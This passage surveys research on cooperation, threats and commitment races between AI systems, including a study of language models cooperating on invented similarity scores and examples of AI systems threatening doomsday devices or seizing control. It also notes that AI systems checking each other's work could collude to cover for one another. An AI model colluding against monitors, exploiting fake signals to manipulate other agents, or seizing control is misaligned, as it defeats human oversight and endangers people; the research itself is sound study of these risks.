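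A signal helps if it separates the programs that would cooperate from those that would not. Two signals can remove equal amounts of uncertainty without separating the same programs, so the kind of information matters as well as the amount. At a caution of 0.7, signals about code require less transparency than signals about behaviour, but at 0.8 the reverse is true.

The exact thresholds have little meaning outside this simulation. They depend on the choice of programs, on the assumption that all eight are equally likely beforehand, and on whether a program can prove within its limit that another program's search will fail, which is unresolved. Under the opposite assumption about such proofs, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at the higher levels of caution it also appears in some ranges of low transparency and disappears in between. Duclaux and colleagues leave open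 whether more transparency generally makes more outcomes sustainable.

The result can also be used to prevent cooperation. When AI systems check each other's work, cooperation can mean covering up for each other. A designer who wants to prevent this would try to keep the systems below the threshold.

### A single number for similarity

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) goes much further in limiting what each player learns about the other. Each player submits a policy that receives only one number, which measures how differently the two policies decide. A trusted mediator might supply the number, or the players might infer it from having used the same software.

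In the paper's simplest example, each player submits a threshold θ as their policy and cooperates if the number they observe is at most θ. That number is the distance between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both players submit θ = 1, the distance is 0 and the error never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate. The paper's payoffs are each 1 higher than those used here, which doesn't change the players' incentives.

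Suppose one player lowers her threshold to 0.8 in order to defect more often. The distance is now 0.2. Her own policy cooperates if the error is at most 0.6, which happens 60% of the time. The other policy cooperates if the error is at most 0.8, so it cooperates 80% of the time. In this game each act of cooperation costs a player 1 and gives the other 3, so she gets 3 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.8 instead of 2. In general, lowering the threshold by d, up to one half, gives her

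3(1 − d) − (1 − 2d) = 2 − d.

She loses because becoming less cooperative also makes her less similar, and the other policy responds. She loses even more if she raises her threshold by d, since that makes the policies less similar and leaves her cooperating all the time.

It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to submit 1, but so is any pair of equal thresholds between 0 and 1. If both submit 0.5, for instance, they cooperate half the time. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

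Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a single number, if it measures the difference between the players' policies in a suitable way, can support any outcome that gives each player at least her minimax payoff, the least the other can hold her to. Some of these outcomes are very unequal, but natural measures favour equal ones. Suppose the measure treats the players alike, is smallest for copies, and reveals little when policies are very different. Then, in symmetric games where each player's action adds a separate amount to everybody's payoff, they show that the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff, because a player who was getting less could submit a copy of the other's policy. Text-matching programs do not favour equal shares in this way.

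They also tested whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating and defecting are both complicated tasks. Across all 26 runs, networks that only learned to respond to each other generally ended in mutual defection. The researchers then trained networks to do well against copies of themselves and against random opponents before letting them learn from each other. These networks reached partial cooperation in 26 of 28 runs. Their average payoff was −2.77, compared with −1 for full cooperation and −5 for full defection. They had cooperated almost fully after the initial training but then partly unlearned it.

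The number has to measure how the policies will make this particular decision. If it stays the same whatever the players submit, the equilibria are those of the original game. A player who could defect more without changing the number would do so, as in the theorem about undetectable deviations.

### Language models and false signs of similarity

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, studied how current language models respond to a stated similarity score. They gave nine models a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, told each how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and recorded ten decisions at each level. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time.

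Six models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, where it did so 70% of the time, but it never cooperated at 100% similarity. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

The models' written reasoning suggests that most of them cooperated for selfish reasons. They often treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, then calculated which choice had the higher expected payoff. This extends the argument for cooperating with a copy to partial copies. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason like a causal decision theorist. Even at a score of 100%, it treated the other player's choice as separate from its own and defected because defection is dominant.

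Kundu and colleagues describe the first way of reasoning with a new kind of equilibrium. A player considering a different action assumes that the other player will switch with her with probability b. If b is 0, this gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and if b is 1, the players choose the action that is best for them when both take it. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only such equilibrium once b exceeds one half. Most of the models needed somewhat more similarity than that to cooperate.

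A similarity score justifies cooperation only if it is evidence of how the other player will choose. To see whether the models checked this, Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from comparing either answers to questions about decision theory, moral dilemmas, everyday interests or expert knowledge, or random coin tosses and die rolls. The stated source made little difference, although the instructions encouraged the models to consider it. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised that agreement between random sequences is uninformative, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random score was 100%. Some models cooperated after being told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

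Models also overestimate their similarity to others. When one model read another's answers and explanations, it usually judged the two models to be very similar, even on expert questions where their answers often differed. Pairs that relied on their own judgements often cooperated, while pairs that saw their measured agreement on those questions defected almost every time.

The models gained from this mistake in the experiment because both players made it. The same models would have lost to an opponent who supplied a false score and then defected. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use invented scores to manipulate AI agents, and that the effects they found may disappear if later models examine the source of a score more critically. People can make a similar mistake. In an experiment the paper cites, participants were more willing to help a stranger who appeared to share their birthday.

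## Threats and the race to commit first

Parfit's traveller gets home if the driver can see that he keeps his word even at a loss. A robber with the same disposition could block the road and threaten to wreck both their cars unless the driver hands over her money. She would believe him for the same reason she would believe the traveller. Whatever makes a promise credible, such as a resolute character or a readable program, can also make a threat credible.

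Parfit distinguishes threats from warnings in *Reasons and Persons*. Someone who says he will do X unless he gets his way is giving a warning if X would be worse only for the other person, and making a threat if X would be worse for both. Only a threat needs a commitment. Parfit imagines a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats but otherwise never acts against his own interests. If everyone can read his intentions, he can demand the largest share of any joint gain. If he has a bomb that would destroy the island he shares with another man, he can make that man his slave by threatening to set it off.

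The slave can free himself by just as visibly becoming someone who ignores threats, because threatening him would then gain nothing. But the outcome depends on who commits first. Parfit adds that the slave's change works only because the man with the bomb has "foolishly" not already threatened to ignore it. If he had, the slave would have acted too late.

### A game of Chicken

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version of Chicken that includes the payoffs below. Each driver can again dare or swerve, but the numbers differ from those used earlier. Alice's payoff comes first.

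| | Bob dares | Bob swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Alice swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other. Suppose Alice throws her steering wheel out of the window while Bob is watching. He can now get 1 by swerving or −9 by daring, so he swerves and she gets 5. If he throws his wheel out first, he gets 5 and she gets 1. If both do it before either has looked, they crash and get −9 each.

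Let c be the probability Alice assigns to Bob having already thrown out his wheel. If she throws out hers, she gets −9 if he has, because they crash, and 5 if he hasn't, because he sees her do it and swerves. Committing is therefore worth 5(1 − c) − 9c = 5 − 14c to her on average. If she keeps her wheel and plans to swerve, she gets 1 if he has committed and, we assume, 3 if he hasn't, for an average of 3 − 2c. Committing is better if c is below 1/6. If both drivers put the chance at 10%, each expects 3.6 from committing and 2.8 from waiting, so both throw out their wheels and crash.

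The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, gives a similar example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. By the time they check, they may have locked in demands that total 120% of it.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that some agents have reason to commit as soon as they can, and that the results may be disastrous. He calls these agents consequentialists, in a narrower sense than usual, because they choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options arose, for instance whether somebody created the situation by making a threat. Kokotajlo describes them as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate,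 and they give in to credible threats unless they have enough reputation at stake. When two of them meet, each gains by committing first.

In Kokotajlo's sense, which agent commits first depends on how much each has learned or worked out about the other when it commits, not on the time at which it does so. Suppose Alice is a program that will choose on Monday without considering Bob at all. On Sunday, Bob runs a copy of her, finds that she will dare no matter what he does, and irrevocably decides to swerve. Bob decides a day earlier, but Alice counts as committing first because he bases his choice on hers, which she makes without considering him.

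Like a driver who watches the other car and reacts, Bob avoids a crash but can be exploited. Alice's designer has a reason to build a program that always dares if she expects Bob to run the copy.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested that a driver could wear a blindfold, because the other driver would gain nothing by throwing out a steering wheel unseen. Kokotajlo replied that refusing to look is much like a commitment to act on one's existing beliefs. If each driver wrongly expects the other to be watching, they can still crash.

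This way of ordering commitments also discourages careful thought. An agent that thinks longer can choose better commitments, but it may also work out what others have committed to and feel compelled to adapt. It therefore has a reason to commit early, when it knows least. Kokotajlo points out that such agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each does better individually by committing sooner. Becoming updateless is an extreme case because it is like making a great many commitments at once, all dependent on the agent's prior.

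Even commitments meant as protection can conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which is the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get.

Suppose they have 100 units to divide, of which the second system can use at most 50, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first system 66.7 and the second 33.3, two-thirds of the most each could get. If each has adopted the standard that favours it, the first claims 66.7 and the second claims 50. Each sees the other's claim as bullying and punishes the other for it.

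### Whether capable agents would race

Kokotajlo argues that the race pushes agents to commit before they are intelligent enough to foresee such disasters and choose better commitments. Even agents wiser than people may make mistakes that people haven't anticipated.

He is not reassured by the rarity of costly threats in human society either. People find it hard to bind themselves for life, but an AI system might do it by changing its own code. Such a system may also be harder to retaliate against and may care less about its reputation. People also do threaten and fight each other, especially where no authority stops them.

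Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that only foolish agents reward this kind of commitment. In the Ultimatum game, two people receive $10 if they agree on how to divide it and nothing otherwise. Yudkowsky considers $5 each fair. If the other player demands $6, Yudkowsky accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand earns the other player slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average. He would accept a demand for $9 with a probability below 5/9. The other player therefore gains nothing by demanding more than $5, however early he commits to the demand.

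Kokotajlo largely agreed, but pointed out that an agent who refuses in this way is not a consequentialist in his sense, since once the demand is fixed, agreeing would bring $4 and refusing brings nothing. He expects agents who deserve to be called rational to handle such cases well. He worries that people may build AI systems that don't, because the standard theories of rational choice are consequentialist in his sense and work well for an agent acting alone.

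Another participant argued that Yudkowsky's rule protects an agent only if its opponents adjust their demands to it. An opponent may have committed to demanding $6 because it expected most people to give in, or because it considers $6 its fair share. Against such an opponent, Yudkowsky's agent averages about $3.33, and both get nothing about one time in six. Wei Dai, who has worked on the problem since 2009, was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. Soto, in a comment on *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, also disagrees with Yudkowsky's view that superintelligent systems will very probably avoid races to commit first.

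Kokotajlo sees some grounds for optimism in the same reasoning. Suppose a share g of drivers swerve in ordinary encounters but dare against anyone who tries to force them. A driver who commits to dare then gets 5 − 14g on average, while one who doesn't try to force anyone gets 3, so committing is worse if more than one driver in seven resists. An agent that expects to meet many such opponents has reason not to try to force anyone, but it needs to know this before it commits.

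*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents don't have to hurry and face few deadlines for committing. One is the moment when an agent reads and verifies the other side's commitments. Until then, it can think about the problem for as long as it needs. Kokotajlo similarly suggested that an agent might study bargaining in general while avoiding detailed thought about what hostile agents are likely to do. But an agent that understands bargaining well may find it hard not to notice what others will demand.

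The same difficulty affects commitments with exceptions. One participant recommended making each commitment depend on the information available when the agent made it, to reduce the harm from ignorance. Kokotajlo replied that the agent still has to choose the exceptions. While thinking about them, it might realise that a certain kind of opponent will threaten it whatever it does, and then make an exception that amounts to giving in.

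### Incompatible demands between readable programs

Programs that can read each other's code can still make incompatible demands. The folk theorems allow many equilibria, and each player may submit a program suited to a different one.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) illustrates this with two people whose AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

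| Slot both choose | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Slot 1** | 3 | 1 |
| **Slot 2** | 1 | 3 |
| **Slot 3** | 1 | 1 |

Player 1 might submit the program "always Slot 1". Player 2 might submit one that chooses Slot 1 if it reads exactly that text and otherwise chooses Slot 2. Player 2 prefers Slot 2 and, with this program, gives it up only when player 1 is committed to Slot 1. If player 1 thinks player 2 will submit this conditional program with probability y and "always Slot 2" otherwise, her expected payoff from "always Slot 1" is 3y. "Always Slot 2" would give her 1 for certain, so she submits "always Slot 1" if y is above one-third.

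Player 2 may reason the same way about her. Both then submit programs that never yield, and both get 0. Each program can read the other, but neither uses what it reads, and the players can no longer change their programs. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium, meaning that each player has done the best she can given her own beliefs, which may be wrong.

A player could instead submit a program that reads her opponent's program and drops its own demand if the two are incompatible. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that she may reject this option because she expects an opponent who knows about the exception to demand more. In Chicken, a commitment that lapses whenever the other driver dares has the same weakness.

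### A delay before commitments become binding

The boomerang protocol tries to stop the race from ending in a crash by making every commitment revocable for a fixed period. Suppose two drivers can make commitments through a shared system that records when it receives them, and that the period is one minute. The protocol then works as follows:

1. Alice commits to daring after one second. Bob has not seen this and does the same a second later.
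2. During the minute that follows, both learn what has happened. Each sends the system a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. The seal is a code that fixes the decision without revealing it.
3. Bob's minute ends after Alice's, so he may make his decision depend on hers, but she may not make hers depend on his. He sends "withdraw if Alice keeps hers", and she sends "keep".
4. After both deadlines, they reveal their decisions and the system enforces them. Alice dares, Bob swerves, and they get 5 and 1 instead of −9 each.

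The decisions have to stay secret, because otherwise the drivers would race to announce that they won't withdraw. So if anyone learns a decision early, the protocol lets them cancel the commitment.

A further rule lets Bob offer Alice something better than the outcome of the race. In the original example, winning is worth 10 to Alice, while Bob loses 20 because he must swerve into a shrubbery. During the delay, he realises that both could stop if he paid her 1 and publicly declared her the braver driver, which would be worth 11 to her and −1 to him. He lets her make her decision depend on whether he follows through, so she can safely withdraw her commitment to dare.

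The protocol relies on external enforcement and requires everyone to use it. A driver who can bind herself elsewhere avoids the delay, so commitments outside the system must be harder to make or less credible. A trusted intermediary could also defeat the secrecy rule by sealing a decision that the driver has already announced. Bob can still dare unconditionally, perhaps to build a reputation for ruthlessness, because the protocol gives both drivers a reason to expect the later one to yield but doesn't force him to.

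It also still rewards being first, since Alice gets 5 because she was a second faster. Recording times doesn't help against an agent that changed its own decision rule before it approached the system. The recorded order is chronological, whereas Kokotajlo's race concerns what each side knew when it decided.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Other researchers try to make conflict less damaging without changing the demands. A Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, is hard to identify if nobody knows what would have happened without it. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether two people should play Chicken or receive $5 each. Which is better for them depends on how they would play.

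In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way round this called a *safe* Pareto improvement, which leaves no party worse off whichever way the original game would have gone. Their proposal was for people who send representatives to play for them (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, 2025). The people jointly agree to give the representatives different goals from their own, chosen so that every possible result is at least as good for both. But each side must be able to verify which goals the other's representative is really pursuing, which requires considerable insight into how it decides.

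Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead let the players decide for themselves through a token game. Alice and Bob each write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, having agreed in advance what to do for each combination, and reveal their papers together. In the 2026 version, Bob can also concede, which gives Alice 8 and him 0 whatever she does. He would never choose this by himself, because swerving is always better for him, but conceding creates a total of 8 that they can share.

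| Written on the papers (Alice, Bob) | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement | How they produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Bob concedes, Alice pays him 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Bob concedes, Alice pays him 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Bob concedes, Alice pays him 4 |
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A lottery with a 5/12 chance of a crash, otherwise both swerve |

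Every original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. This halves both what a driver gains by daring when the other swerves, from 2 to 1, and what she loses by daring when the other dares, from 10 to 5. Daring is therefore still worthwhile only if she thinks the other driver will dare with probability below 1/6. If both drivers put that probability at 10%, both write "dare", as they would have in the original game, but each gets −2 on average instead of −9.

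They could not have agreed to take 4 each if both expected to get 5 by daring. They can accept the token game without agreeing about who would have won, but they must believe that people never choose an action that is always worse than another, and that people play two games with the same structure in the same way. Someone who thinks the other driver will become bolder because a crash is now less harmful may refuse to take part.

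The players also have to carry out the agreement once they have seen the papers. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that courts or reputation could enforce it, since anyone can check afterwards whether the players did what they promised. Such enforcement is physical, although the agreement works by preserving the logic of the original game.

A related idea, which the Center on Long-Term Risk calls a surrogate goal, applies directly to threats. An agent designs its successor to care about something the agent itself doesn't value, and to give in to threats against that thing as readily as to threats against what the agent does value. If threats against the surrogate are slightly easier to carry out, a threatener will prefer to make them. The threatener can demand as much as before, but if bargaining fails, it destroys something the original agent never valued.

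### Renegotiation between programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues put a safe Pareto improvement inside the programs themselves. Each player starts with a default program and wraps it in a renegotiation program, which does the following:

1. It checks whether the opponent is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default program.
2. If so, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
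3. If the result is wasteful, it looks up the replacement that each program proposes, which must be worse for neither player.
4. If the two replacements match, it plays its part in the replacement. Otherwise it plays its part in the original result.

In the meeting example, suppose both defaults always choose their owner's preferred slot, and both programs replace any mismatch with Slot 3. The defaults would choose Slots 1 and 2, which gives both players 0. Both programs detect the mismatch, propose Slot 3 and choose it, so each player gets 1.

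Suppose player 1 thinks there is a 60% chance that player 2 will yield and a 40% chance that he will insist. Her plain demand for Slot 1 is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If an insistent opponent would also renegotiate, wrapping the demand raises this to 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. If he would not, it stays at 1.8. She does not have to lower her demand, so wrapping it seems to carry no risk.

This assumes she is certain that no opponent will treat her worse because her program can renegotiate. The yielding program described earlier would treat her worse, because it yields only to the exact text "always Slot 1" and would not detect the same demand inside a longer program. An opponent might also hold out more often because a mismatch is now less harmful. If she thinks he will yield with probability y, renegotiating is worth 3y + (1 − y) = 1 + 2y to her, which is less than 1.8 if y is below 0.4.

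The players may also disagree about which replacement to use. A coin toss between Slots 1 and 2 would give each of them 2 on average, while a lottery that picks Slot 1 three times in four would give them 2.5 and 1.5. If their programs require different lotteries, the players fall back to 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer recognised that the solution to the original bargaining problem therefore contains a second one.

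DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem by letting each program propose a set of acceptable replacements. Player 1's program might accept anything that gives player 2 a payoff of at most 1, and player 2's program might accept anything that gives player 1 at most 1. The two sets overlap, and the best result in the overlap gives both players a payoff of 1. If player 2's set also includes Slot 1, player 1 can still get 3. The programs need a rule for choosing from the overlap, but the players have no reason to disagree about which rule to use, because they can adjust their sets to produce the same results under any rule.

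Under further assumptions about beliefs, each player is provably willing to use a program that secures her the lowest payoff she could get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. In the meeting example, this minimum is 1, the same payoff a player gets by giving in completely.

But it also means that an opponent who holds out against a firm demand gets 1 instead of 0, which is as much as he would get by yielding. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that offering this fallback unconditionally invites exploitation. It suggests offering it only to opponents who do not bargain harder because of it, but has yet to confirm that the formal argument still works. A program would then have to verify how its opponent would have behaved without the offer to renegotiate, which is harder than reading what the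 opponent will do now.

### What different beliefs can still spoil

Renegotiation limits the harm from a mistaken belief but does not correct it. In the meeting example, both players expect the other to yield, and both get 1 when a coin toss would have given them 2 each. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that further rounds of renegotiation may hardly help. If each player expects the other to concede almost everything by the last round, each offers only a little at a time. Every round improves the result slightly, but the players can still finish barely above 1.

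The outcome reached by renegotiation can itself be a serious conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, both may agree not to use the device, but they still disagree about the shares, and each then tries to seize control. This outcome is safe only in comparison with triggering the device.

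Beliefs about renegotiation also affect whether it prevents conflict. A system that expects others to exploit its willingness to renegotiate may refuse to take part, and if either side refuses, both default programs run unchanged. Even willing participants may raise their original demands because they expect failure to do less harm. For example, a system might demand 60% from everyone, though it would demand only 50% from an opponent it knew would not renegotiate. If it meets such an opponent, the higher demand makes conflict more likely.

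The race to commit first can also rule out the remedy, a surrogate goal, before anyone considers it. In one of the Center's examples, developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, a sensible precaution against losing control of it. If a war then kills everyone who could give approval, the system can no longer adopt a surrogate goal, even if doing so would make further conflict less destructive for every side.
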